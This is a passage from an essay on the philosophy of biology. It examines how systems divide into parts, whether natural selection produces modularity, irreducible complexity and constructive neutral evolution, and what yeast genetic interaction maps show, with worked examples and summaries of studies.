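### Why the parts depend on the question

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has developed an account of levels in which how a system divides into components depends on the activity being considered. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver define a component of a mechanism as a part whose activity contributes to what the whole mechanism is doing, and they place it one level below that activity. When a mouse learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus contributes to the learning, strengthening synapses contribute to what the hippocampus does, and receptor molecules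 contribute to the strengthening.

These levels exist only within one mechanism. It makes no sense to ask whether a horse is at a higher or lower level than another animal's hippocampus, since neither is a component of the other. Nature as a whole doesn't have a layer of molecules, a layer of cells and a layer of organs, each with its own science.

Craver's test for a component is mutual manipulability. Interfering with a mouse's hippocampus changes how the mouse learns, and having the mouse learn changes activity in its hippocampus. Passing this test is enough to make something a component, but Povich and Craver accept that some components fail it. For example, the walls around an engine's pistons do not change while the engine runs, and if two parts do the same job, disabling one may have no effect.

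Because the activity determines which parts count, one organ can have several lists of parts. An explanation of how the heart pumps blood includes its muscle and valves. The heart also releases a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete more salt, and an explanation of that leaves out the valves. In Simon's approach, by contrast, measured interactions determine the modules, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Having a separate list for each activity is a problem for systems-level reductionism, which needs a small set of parts for the whole organism. Even if every list is accurate, together they might contain too many parts.

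### Organisation through shared protocols

Even a correct list of parts may miss what holds a system together. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, argue that the most important regularities in complex systems are protocols, the shared rules by which parts connect. They use clothes as an example. Suppose a wardrobe has ten kinds of garment, such as socks, coats and hats, with ten garments of each kind. Each kind has its place on the body and in the order of layers. Choosing one garment of each kind gives 10^10 possible outfits, while choosing garments without any rules gives 2^100 possible heaps, which is more than 10^30. Only about one heap in 10^20 is an outfit, but anyone who follows a few simple rules can assemble billions of outfits without ever making a useless heap.

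Doyle and Csete describe rules about how parts connect as "constraints that deconstrain", because fixing the connections leaves the parts free to vary. Sewing, for example, is a fairly uniform process that turns all sorts of cloth into all sorts of garments. Similarly, cells use much the same machinery to read very different genes, and much the same core chemistry to turn many foods into many products. This sharing also makes cells vulnerable, because a virus can exploit the machinery that reads genes.

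They warn that garments are a misleading model of parts in general. A coat remains a coat when its owner takes it off, but the threads in its cloth do their job only when woven together, so someone looking for removable units would find the coat and overlook how the threads are woven.

Protocols can also be hard to see because they often exist to cope with difficult conditions. In perfect weather, a paper garment works about as well as a woven one, and an observer might conclude that weaving serves no purpose. Mild laboratory conditions can therefore hide the organisation that matters most, which is a good reason to heed Wimsatt's warning about the environment.

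This is encouraging for people who hope to find a few rules, but less so for those who want the rules to explain everything, because someone who knows how clothes go together still can't say what a particular person is wearing. The clothing example also shows only that protocols *could* organise a system this way, so biologists have to establish case by case that they do.

### Whether the strategy could fail

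An obvious objection to the middle view is that nothing seems to count against it. If one part doesn't explain an activity, defenders of the view look for several parts, and if separate parts don't explain it, they turn to an integrated system. Povich and Craver say they use "mechanism" permissively, and they include networks with no modules between the single elements and the whole. Wimsatt observes that reductionists always blame a failed explanation on a wrong or incomplete description of the system. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* argues that most complex biological systems violate both assumptions, because of context and constraints that act on the whole. If the middle view can accommodate this result as easily as its opposite, it predicts very little.

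A research strategy is advice, which can be useful without being true or false. But a specific claim about where something is located in a system can make predictions that could fail. When Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed in the early 1900s that hereditary factors are located on chromosomes, they had little direct evidence. The philosopher Lindley Darden later listed ten correspondences between the two, and Wimsatt points out that only three could have been known at the time. Most of the others were predictions. For example, organisms have far more inherited characters than chromosomes, so some characters should tend to be inherited together, and they are. Wimsatt counted another 43 predictions from the same research programme by the early 1920s.

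The integrated account of fermentation also led to claims that could have proved wrong. In 1937 Dorothy Needham noticed that muscle extracts produced more of an energy-storing phosphate compound than the known reactions could supply. She inferred that the pathway must make ATP at a second point, and confirmed it with a colleague the same year. So moving to a more complicated model isn't necessarily an excuse, though it is one if the new model only accounts for the old failure and leads to no further discoveries.

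These examples are a better defence of individual hypotheses than of the general policy. Anyone who claims that decomposition *usually* works in biology needs to say beforehand what would count as failure. One test, White's criterion, is to measure how the parts behave in isolation, predict the behaviour of the whole, and check whether the parts obey the same laws inside it. They also need a fair sample, because the history of science, like Alon's textbook, over-represents solved problems. A better sample would include abandoned attempts and trials of the same methods on systems whose workings are already known.

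## Whether selection produces modules

How often decomposition works depends partly on how often evolution makes separable parts. Organisms seem to have parts at every scale, from sections of a protein to whole organs. But when researchers simulate evolution and reward systems for doing one fixed task, they usually get a tangle of interdependent parts, as Thompson did with his chip. Either the simulations leave out something that matters in nature, or organisms are less modular than they look.

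*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains why the simulations turn out this way. Non-modular solutions vastly outnumber modular ones and usually work slightly better. Even a population that starts with modules soon loses them, because there are so many possible links between modules that adding at least one of them would nearly always help.

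### Measuring modularity

Researchers usually measure the modularity of a network with a number called Q. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share expected if the same links joined nodes at random:

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

Here L is the number of links in the network, l is the number inside one group, and d is the sum of its members' link counts. Since every link has two ends, d/2L is the group's share of all the ends. Squaring it gives the chance that a link placed at random would have both ends in the group.

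Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all. Each triangle has three internal links. Two of its corners have two links each and the third has three, so d is 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is 0.357. A worse division gives a lower Q. If one group contains only the two corners of a triangle that have two links each, and the other four nodes form the second group, Q is 0.122. Treating the whole network as one group gives a Q of zero.

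In practice, a program tries many divisions and reports the highest Q it finds. This flatters sparse networks, because a random network with few links has patches that are denser by chance, and the program finds them. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated thousands of random networks with ten nodes each. Those with 20 links had an average Q of 0.28, while those with 50 links averaged 0.14, although neither kind had any modular design. Many studies therefore use a normalised score:

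Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average for shuffled versions of the network, and Qmax is an estimate of the highest possible score. A network no more modular than its shuffled versions scores zero.

### Goals that change but keep their subproblems

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that the simulations lacked a changing environment. They evolved small logic circuits with two pairs of inputs. One goal was to switch on the output if the inputs differed within *both* pairs. When this goal stayed fixed, a typical solution was a compact circuit of ten logic gates with no obvious modules.

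Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs". Both goals require comparing the inputs within each pair, so they share two subproblems. The evolved circuits were slightly larger, with 11 gates in one example, but they had a module for each pair and a third that combined the results. When the goal switched, only a few connections had to change.

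Changing the goal also made evolution faster, even though each circuit had less time to adapt. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) reports that the speed-up was greater for harder problems. For logic circuits, it was roughly proportional to T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed with a fixed goal. A problem that takes ten times as long with a fixed goal therefore takes only about twice as long with varying goals. But the new goals had to share subproblems with the old ones. Unrelated goals usually produced no modules and rarely saved time.

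The 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues shows simply why this happens. A system has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The first goal is to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into the outputs 1 and 1. A modular system can do this by copying each input to its own output, and a tangled system can do it by making both outputs the average of the two inputs. Each system's penalty is the sum of its squared weights, which is 1² + 1² = 2 for the modular system and 4 × 0.5² = 1 for the tangled one, so the tangled system does better when this is the only goal.

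The second goal is to turn 1 and −1 into 1 and −1. The averaging system fails, because both its outputs are zero, while the copying system still works. If the goals alternate quickly enough, the copying system, which is modular, is the best available.

Switching goals speeds up evolution for a related reason. With only the first goal, any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct first output. Once evolution reaches one of these pairs, only small differences in penalty favour one pair over another, so further change is slow. With both goals, the only correct weights are 1 and 0, and every switch produces strong selection towards them. If the goal stops changing, the system gradually loses its modularity.

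### Making connections expensive

In this model, a penalty on connections favours the tangled system, because many weak links incur a smaller penalty than a few strong ones. If the penalty depended on the *number* of links, it would be 2 for the copying system and 4 for the averaging one. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested penalties based on the number of links. Such a penalty also makes sense for nerves, since each fibre takes material and energy to build and maintain.

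They evolved networks that received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether there was an object on both sides. In half of the experiments, which had 50 runs each, selection depended only on accuracy on the 256 possible images. In the other half, selection also favoured shorter total wiring, but wiring length counted only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

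| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and short wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The goal never changed while these modules evolved. When Clune and colleagues varied the goal on the same problem, modularity rose at best to about the level that wiring costs produced. Combining varying goals with wiring costs raised it further.

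The networks might have divided into left and right modules because the task did, as National Geographic noted, so the researchers also used a task that needs information from the whole retina, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Networks with wiring costs still had a higher Q than those without, although the difference was smaller.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because the networks with a wiring penalty had fewer links, and Clune and colleagues reported the raw Q, which tends to be higher in sparse networks whether or not they have a modular design. The left–right split is better evidence, because a random sparse network would be unlikely to divide so often in the place that suits the task. The split didn't arise just because links between neighbouring inputs were penalized less. Penalizing the number of links instead of their length gave similar results, and modularity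 stayed high when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs.

Espinosa-Soto simulated gene networks and concluded that sparseness alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for modules, but that it strengthens other causes. He favours one such cause, the evolution of new patterns of gene activity, as when an animal acquires a new type of cell. Some genes have to behave the same way in the old and new cells, while others have to switch on or off. A link between the two sets tends to make a gene switch when it shouldn't, or stay the same when it should change, so selection removes these links. Unlike modules that depend on varying goals, modules formed this way persist after the new pattern has evolved.

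### What the causes predict about organisms

If varying goals produce modules, an organism's parts should match the demands that change independently. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of Alon's argument, gives examples. An animal that moves to a new place may need to eat different food while breathing the same air, and it has separate organs for digestion and breathing. Bacteria that swim towards useful chemicals have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. But the ribosome, which builds proteins, has had nearly the same job throughout the history of life, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. If the argument is right, some of the cell's oldest and most essential machinery will be the hardest to divide into parts with separate jobs.

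These examples are plausible, but Alon could choose them after seeing the organisms. *Facilitated Variation* offers a stricter prediction. It reports that systems evolved under varying goals adapt especially well to new goals related to the old ones, so organisms with this history should cope better with new combinations of familiar demands than with wholly unfamiliar demands.

It is also unclear whether real environments change at the right speed. The circuits faced a new goal every 20 generations, which is less than a day for a fast-growing bacterium and about 500 years for humans. Even a very helpful mutation can take hundreds of generations to spread, so a goal that changed this often would usually change back before any new mutation had spread. Selection could still act on variants that were already common, or respond more slowly to environmental changes that last longer, but Clune and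 colleagues found that varying goals had less effect when they changed infrequently.

If wiring costs produce modules, then modules should be clearest where links are long or use a lot of resources, even in a constant environment. Nervous systems are the best candidates, because several studies have found that neurons are arranged in ways that keep total wiring short. Wiring costs are much less certain in cells. Clune and colleagues hypothesize that extra links could slow a cell's responses or use up the limited space where proteins bind to DNA.

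The results may not carry over to large systems, either. Clune's networks had at most 23 nodes, so removing one link noticeably reduced the total connection cost. When the simulation took that cost into account, it selected the network with the lower cost from two equally accurate ones, however small the difference. In a real population, the benefit of removing one link from a large network may be too small to overcome drift. Selection could still favour mutations that remove many links at once, as a change in how neurons grow might.

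### Evidence from bacterial metabolism

Bacteria allow a more systematic test because biologists have mapped the chemical reactions of many species. Parter, Kashtan and Alon compared 117 species in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). They represented each species' reactions as a network, with the molecules a cell processes as nodes and the reactions between them as links. They sorted the species into six classes by how variable their environments are, from bacteria that live only in or on a host, where conditions are most constant, to soil bacteria, where they vary most.

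Species from more variable habitats had more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63. They also tended to have larger networks, and when the researchers controlled for size, the correlation fell to 0.24. The sample was uneven, with 35 host-dependent species but only three from soil.

A comparison of two related bacteria suggested how modules might disappear. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, although both produce one intermediate molecule in common. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, always has to make histidine for its host. It relies on the histidine pathway for the shared intermediate, and the two pathways have partly merged. If varying goals maintain modules, this merging is expected in a species whose conditions became constant. But *Buchnera* also has a small effective population, so drift may have removed the spare genes even if losing them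 gave no advantage.

The wider correlation has not held up well. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species. The correlation was 0.31 with an older database of reactions and −0.03 with a newer one. The newer networks had on average 59% more molecules and 69% more links. In species from variable habitats, many of the added links joined molecules already in the network, which made the networks less modular, while in host-dependent species the added links more often formed new pathways. Takemoto concludes that the original correlation was probably due to missing data, but he accepts that a better measure of habitat variability might reveal a real effect.

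Even a reliable correlation between changing habitats and modularity wouldn't show that the habitats cause the modularity. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that species with modular networks may be better at colonising new habitats (*Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, 2012).

A third possibility is that any cell able to live on many foods needs modules. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) used a computer to sample random networks of 831 reactions, the number in their model of *E. coli*, and kept only those that could support growth on a given number of foods. They defined a module as a group of reactions whose rates always stay in fixed proportion, like the steps of a simple pathway. Nothing in the procedure favoured modularity or fast adaptation, but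 the more foods a network could use, the more of its reactions belonged to modules, because extra foods tended to need their own short pathways into the rest of the network.

### Modules without separate functions

Samal's modules are groups of reactions that work together, but a high Q describes only the wiring. Parter and colleagues checked whether the groups in their networks matched known functions, such as making amino acids. The groups mostly matched in species from variable habitats, but in species from constant habitats a group usually mixed several functions. Similarly, in 44% of the retina networks evolved with a penalty for wiring, the division with the highest Q did not separate the left and right inputs.

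In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman trained artificial neural networks built from two densely connected halves with fewer links between them, and measured whether each half specialised. Modular wiring generally did not guarantee specialised functions unless the separation was extreme. Specialisation also required an environment whose features could be separated, and it was more likely when the network had few resources. The networks were small and artificial, but the results are enough to refute the assumption that separate wiring must produce separate functions.

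Salatiello, who is much more favourable to modularity, reviews studies in which training with a preference for short connections produced modular networks. In one of them, the networks also had "mixed selectivity", meaning single units responded to combinations of features. So a neuroscientist could find real modules in such a network and still be wrong to label each unit with a single function.

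### Telling favoured modules from by-products

If selection favours modules for their own sake, organisms should be more modular than their mutations and other needs would make them. Samal and colleagues accounted for one of these needs, the ability to grow on many foods, by comparing *E. coli* with random networks that could live on the same 89 carbon sources. *E. coli* had more of its reactions in modules than about 97% of these networks. This hints at selection for modules, but *E. coli* can also use various sources of nitrogen and sulphur that the simulation left out, and needing to process these might account for the excess.

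In *Detecting natural selection in trait-trait coevolution*, Jiang and Zhang (2023) used measurements of 220 features of yeast cells, such as aspects of their shape, in 4,817 strains that each lacked one gene, to find which features tend to change together when a mutation occurs. They compared this baseline with how the features had changed together among 16 natural strains. For 28% of the pairs of features, the correlation in the natural strains differed significantly from the baseline, and fewer than 1% of simulations without selection produced that many differences. Jiang and Zhang conclude that selection has made these features more modular. However, biologists don't know what most of the features do, and modular traits need not come from modular wiring.

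Neither baseline shows which kind of selection is responsible. To find out, researchers could divide one bacterial strain into three groups of populations and give the first a constant diet, the second changing diets that recombine the same few nutrients, and the third changing diets that share no subproblems. If varying goals maintain modules, normalised modularity should fall in every group except the second. If modules are by-products of mutation or wiring costs, the three groups should stay about equally modular. Lenski's populations, which have lived on the same diet since 1988, could already serve as the first group.

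## Irreducible complexity: whether parts that need one another can be understood apart

A system can have clearly separate parts and still stop working if it loses any one of them. A mousetrap without its spring, for example, catches no mice. Biologists call this property irreducible complexity. The name doesn't justify the common assumption that such a system can't be explained through its parts, partly because scientists use "irreducible" for at least three different things.

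### Three meanings of "irreducible"

A process can also be irreducible in the sense that nobody can predict its outcome without working through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Some simple processes do have a shortcut. For example, a row of cells might start with one cell on and the rest off, and at each step a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on at the previous step. A mathematician can show, without simulating this, that after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are on, each 1,024 places from the start. Under another rule, a cell is on if its left neighbour was on and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were off, or if its left neighbour was off and at least one of the other two was on. The resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram thinks there is no comparable shortcut for predicting it.

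There are also things with no description shorter than themselves, like Simon's sequence without a regularity. The three properties bear on different claims about reduction:

| Property | Example | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails if it loses any part | A mousetrap | Removing a part reveals its function |
| The outcome has no shortcut | Wolfram's random-looking pattern | Someone who knows the rules can predict the whole |
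| No shorter description exists | A list of random digits | A few parts and rules are enough |

A system can have any one of these properties without the others. Wolfram's pattern has a very short description, namely the rule and the starting row. A list of random digits has no short description, but anyone can read off the 500th digit at once, and losing one digit leaves the rest intact.

Systems-level reductionism would be refuted outright only if no short description existed. If an organism were computationally irreducible, a few rules might still generate everything it does, but knowing them would be much less useful. Even then, biologists might be able to predict summaries of its behaviour, just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

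Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, argues that this kind of unpredictability limits natural selection too. If small changes to a complicated process have unforeseeable effects, selection can only improve fairly simple features, which would help explain why organisms have separate organs. Wolfram based this partly on failed attempts to find programs with specified complex behaviour by gradual improvement. A later essay from the Wolfram Institute, *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, reports much more success with a broader goal. Its method was to mutate the rules for rows of cells and keep any change that let the pattern last at least as long before dying out. This nearly always produced long-lived patterns, often intricate ones, including one that lasted 723 steps. So selection can produce complicated behaviour from a simple rule, at least when many different behaviours would count as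 success.

### How an asset becomes a necessity

The geneticist Hermann Muller expected evolution to produce systems that need all their parts. In 1918 he argued that a new part is often merely useful at first, and becomes necessary when other parts later change in ways that depend on it. Lungs, for example, helped some early fish survive in water with little oxygen, but those fish also had gills. Their descendants on land lost the gills and now die without lungs.

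The biochemist Michael Behe drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), which made the term "irreducible complexity" famous. He argued that if a system needs all its parts, any earlier version missing one would not have worked, so natural selection would have had nothing to favour. His examples included blood clotting and the bacterial flagellum. He accepted that such a system might have evolved by a roundabout route, but thought this too improbable for complicated systems, and inferred that someone had designed them.

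The argument assumes that earlier versions were the present system minus a part. There are several ways for this to be false:

- An earlier version may have had a part that has since disappeared. A stone arch collapses if it loses a stone, but builders can put it up one stone at a time on a wooden frame and then take the frame away.
- The parts may have done something else. The bones that carry sound through the mammalian ear were once part of the jaw.
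- The system may have worked without the part until something else changed, as Muller described.

Since Behe allowed for roundabout routes, pointing out that they exist doesn't fully answer him. His opponents also need to show that evolution can take them reasonably often.

### Programs that need most of their instructions

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested this with computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. The original program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs ran faster if they evolved to perform any of nine logic functions, and harder functions gave larger increases in speed. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every place where they match. Only one of the 26 available kinds of instruction performs logic, and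 a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one that the researchers examined closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. By Behe's definition, those 35 instructions formed an irreducibly complex system, but only one mutation separated the program from a parent that couldn't perform EQU. Nearly all the necessary instructions were already in the parent, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

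The route was not a steady climb. The mutation just before the final one disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. They also changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
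| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary, but programs needed some useful intermediate steps. The researchers can be criticized for arranging for these steps to exist, but they reply, correctly, that evolutionary theory requires such steps. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a system can't have evolved gradually if it now needs all its parts. The Panda's Thumb's *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004) calls computer models of evolution a thorn in the side of intelligent design's proponents. But the experiment can't show that the flagellum, or any other biological system, had useful intermediates. Biologists need evidence about the system's history to show that.

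### A pump that came to need another protein

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, reconstructed part of such a history. The V-ATPase, a pump that cells use to make some of their compartments acidic, contains a rotating ring of proteins. In animals, the ring has one copy of the protein Vma16 and several copies of another, Vma3. In fungi, a third protein, Vma11, always occupies one of the places next to Vma16. Yeast cells need all three proteins for the pump to work, and without a working pump they can't grow when calcium levels are high.

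Vma3 and Vma11 are descended from one protein, whose gene was duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, about 800 million years ago. The researchers used 139 related proteins from living species to infer the sequence of this ancestor. They then made genes for it and for early versions of its two descendants, and put them into modern yeast:

| Protein added | Yeast lacking Vma3 | Yeast lacking Vma11 |
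|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, before the duplication | grows | grows |
| Early Vma3 | grows | does not grow |
| Early Vma11 | does not grow | grows |

So the ancestor could do both jobs, and each descendant had lost one of them. The ancestor only partly restored growth in yeast that lacked both Vma3 and Vma11. This could mean that the three-protein ring works better, or that an ancient protein fits imperfectly with a modern Vma16. The second explanation seems more likely, because yeast lacking all three proteins grew when the researchers added the ancestor together with an ancient version of Vma16.

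To find out what the descendants had lost, the researchers attached each protein to one end or the other of Vma16, which fixed its position in the ring. The ancestor worked on either side, but early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. Single mutations could account for most of this loss. One mutation from Vma11's history stopped the ancestor from doing Vma3's job, and one from Vma3's history greatly weakened the ancestor's ability to do Vma11's job.

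### Complexity without an advantage

A system can come to need more parts even if the extra parts never make it work better. Arlin Stoltzfus named this process constructive neutral evolution in 1999. The ring probably went through the following steps:

1. A copying error duplicated the ancestral gene, so the cell had a spare.
2. A mutation stopped one copy from fitting on one side of Vma16. Before the duplication this would have disabled the pump, but now the other copy could fill the place.
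3. The mutation spread by genetic drift, since it did little or no harm.
4. The other copy lost its ability to fit on the opposite side. This was also harmless, because the first copy still fitted there.
5. The ring now needed both proteins, so selection removed any new mutation that disabled either of them.

The losses could have happened in the other order, but either way, dependencies tend to accumulate. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains that only a reversal of the original mutation would restore the simpler state, while many different mutations could add further dependencies.

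A spare gene can also disappear. A calculation shows how often both copies become necessary instead. It is based on a model that Allan Force, Michael Lynch and colleagues published in 1999, and it assumes that only harmless mutations spread. Suppose mutations stop a copy from fitting on a given side at rate *a* and disable a copy completely at rate *c*.

The first change is a partial loss with probability 2a/(2a + c). After that, three harmless changes are possible. The damaged copy can lose its other side, at rate *a*, or be disabled, at rate *c*, and in both cases it becomes useless. Or the intact copy can lose the opposite side, at rate *a*, which makes both copies necessary. The total probability that both become necessary is therefore:

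P = 2a/(2a + c) × a/(2a + c) = 2a²/(2a + c)²

If complete loss of a gene copy is as common as losing a particular side, the probability P that a duplication creates a new dependency is 2/9, or about 22%. If complete loss is four times as common, P is about 5.6%. Most spare genes disappear, but 1,000 duplications would still create about 56 new dependencies without any benefit to the organism.

The ring seems to have evolved in a similar way in other species. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight independent duplications that resemble the one in fungi. This suggests that the change happens easily, but it doesn't show that it was neutral, since a useful specialisation might also evolve repeatedly. Finnigan and colleagues found no new function under the conditions in which the ring is known to matter, but yeast may benefit from the change in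 some other way. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, points out that nobody can ever rule out a subtle advantage, but considers neutrality the most justifiable default.

It is less clear how many other complex systems arose this way. In *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) list many candidates, including much of the machinery that cells use to process genetic messages, but say that most or all of those that lack detailed experiments are speculative. They also give a counterexample in haemoglobin, the four-unit protein that carries oxygen in blood. Its ancestor may have started to form pairs without any benefit, but it gained useful properties as soon as the pairs joined into fours.

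### What an indispensable part does

The programs and the protein ring show that irreducibly complex systems can evolve in small steps, but this doesn't mean that biologists can understand their parts one at a time. The program that performed EQU evolved gradually, yet many of its instructions served several functions at once, so a list that gave each instruction only one function would be wrong.

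The parts of a system can sometimes be understood separately even if the system fails without one of them. Wimsatt's electronic oscillator stops without its capacitor, but an engineer can still explain the oscillator from its parts, and a mousetrap is even easier to explain this way.

Irreducible complexity undermines the method of removing a part to see what it does. If removing any part has the same result, the results don't show how the parts differ. A mousetrap fails if either its spring or its catch is missing, although the spring stores energy and the catch releases it. Similarly, yeast fails to grow in high calcium if any one of the proteins Vma3, Vma11 or Vma16 is missing. Finnigan and colleagues learned how these proteins differ by swapping them and fixing their positions rather than deleting them.

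Deletion alone might even have suggested the wrong explanation, that Vma11 gives the yeast pump an ability the animal version lacks. The pump needs Vma11 because Vma3 can no longer fill one of the places next to Vma16. This explanation is quite simple, but it depends on the relationship between two proteins and on how one of them used to work. The University of Oregon's *Evolution of complexity reconstructed using 'molecular time travel'* quotes Joseph Thornton, one of the researchers, as saying that such complexes "really aren't like precision-engineered machines at all." Even if he is right, biologists were able to take this one apart and work out what the pieces do.

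### How often genes depend on one another

Biologists can measure dependence more systematically by disabling two genes at a time. They first measure how fast cells grow with each mutation alone, as a fraction of the normal rate. If the mutations act independently, the growth rate with both should usually be the product of the two separate rates. For example, if one mutation reduces growth to 0.8 and another to 0.7, cells with both should grow at 0.56. The interaction is negative if the cells grow more slowly than expected, say at 0.3, and positive if they grow faster, say at 0.7. A positive interaction can happen when both genes help build the same structure, because once losing one gene has broken the structure, losing the other does no further harm.

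Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, did this for 5,416 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. Where a cell can't live without a gene, they used mutations that only partly disable it. They constructed about 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The share is:

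(550,000 + 350,000) / 23,000,000 = 3.9%

This is a share of double mutants, not of gene pairs. The 5,416 genes form only about 14.7 million possible pairs, so the researchers must have tested many pairs more than once, for example with different mutations of the same gene.

Studying genes separately would miss many interactions, even though about 96% of the combinations showed no clear interaction. An average gene had about 100 negative and 65 positive interactions, and essential genes had about five times as many as the others. If two strains of yeast differed by disabling mutations in 100 genes, about 190 of the 4,950 pairs among those genes would interact at the average rate. The experiment could also miss interactions that were weak, occurred only in other growing conditions, or needed three mutations at once.

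### Grouping genes by the company they keep

The dependence between genes is itself useful information. Costanzo and colleagues recorded how each gene interacted with all the others, which they call its interaction profile, and compared the profiles. Suppose that genes A, B and C have the following scores with four other genes, where each score is the actual growth rate minus the expected one:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
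|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The profiles of A and B have a correlation of 0.89, so these genes probably have related functions, even if they don't interact with each other. C's profile isn't correlated with either.

With real profiles, groups of genes with correlations above 0.4 tended to belong to the same protein complex or pathway. At correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, these groups merged into larger ones that shared a broader process, such as copying and repairing DNA. Below 0.2, the groups corresponded to compartments of the cell, such as the nucleus. The groups matched what biologists already knew about the genes, which is impressive because the researchers had used only growth rates to find them.

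The researchers also used the map to make testable predictions. One essential gene of unknown function had a profile like those of genes that help finish the ends of genetic messages. When the researchers damaged this gene, which they later named *IPA1*, the cells made many errors in finishing these messages.

Yeast provides real evidence of modules in Simon's sense. Among pairs of genes for the same essential protein complex, 63% had a negative interaction, about 15 times the expected share. However, the hierarchy of groups came from 936 mutants, selected because each had a profile very similar to that of at least one other gene. About 1,000 genes had few interactions and uninformative profiles. Others had many interactions but didn't clearly belong to any one group. The genes for Hsp90, a protein that supports many signalling pathways, interact with genes across the map. So yeast has many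 modules, but some of its most widely connected genes lie outside them.

### Thousands of causes that add up

Human height seems much easier to divide into separate contributions. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in height among people. But the first three large searches for the variants responsible, covering more than 50,000 people, found only 54 relevant places in the genome, which together explained about 5% of the variation.

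In a later and much larger search, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* reports that these variants account for nearly all of the heritability that common variants can explain in people of European ancestry. The map is far less complete for people of other ancestries.

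Geneticists usually assume that the effects add up, an approach that *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* traces to the statistician Ronald Fisher. They predict height as:

height = baseline + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), and each b is the average effect of one copy. The effects are tiny. If 12,000 variants had equal effects and each had a frequency of 50% in the population, an effect of about half a millimetre per copy could produce a standard deviation of 4 centimetres.

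Using this formula requires no simulation, and removing one term hardly changes the answer. But it has thousands of terms, and unless someone finds a rule that generates them, it can only be written as a long list. Height is therefore close to the opposite of a mousetrap. Its causes are statistically separable, but they are far too numerous to be the small set of parts that systems-level reductionism requires.

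Additive effects also don't show that the genes work separately in the body. Imagine a trait that appears only if someone has a working version of both gene A and gene B. Neither has any effect without the other, so together they form a tiny irreducibly complex system. For simplicity, suppose that everyone has one copy of each gene, and that a fraction p of the population has a working version of each, independently of the other. Adding up separate average effects then accounts for 2p/(1 + p) of the variation:

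| Share with a working version of each gene | Variation explained by adding separate effects |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

When 90% of people have a working B, whether a person has a working A nearly always determines whether they have the trait, so A appears to have an effect of its own. A geneticist studying this population could predict the trait well by adding the two genes' effects, and might never notice that neither gene has an effect without the other.

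## Degeneracy: what follows when different parts do the same job

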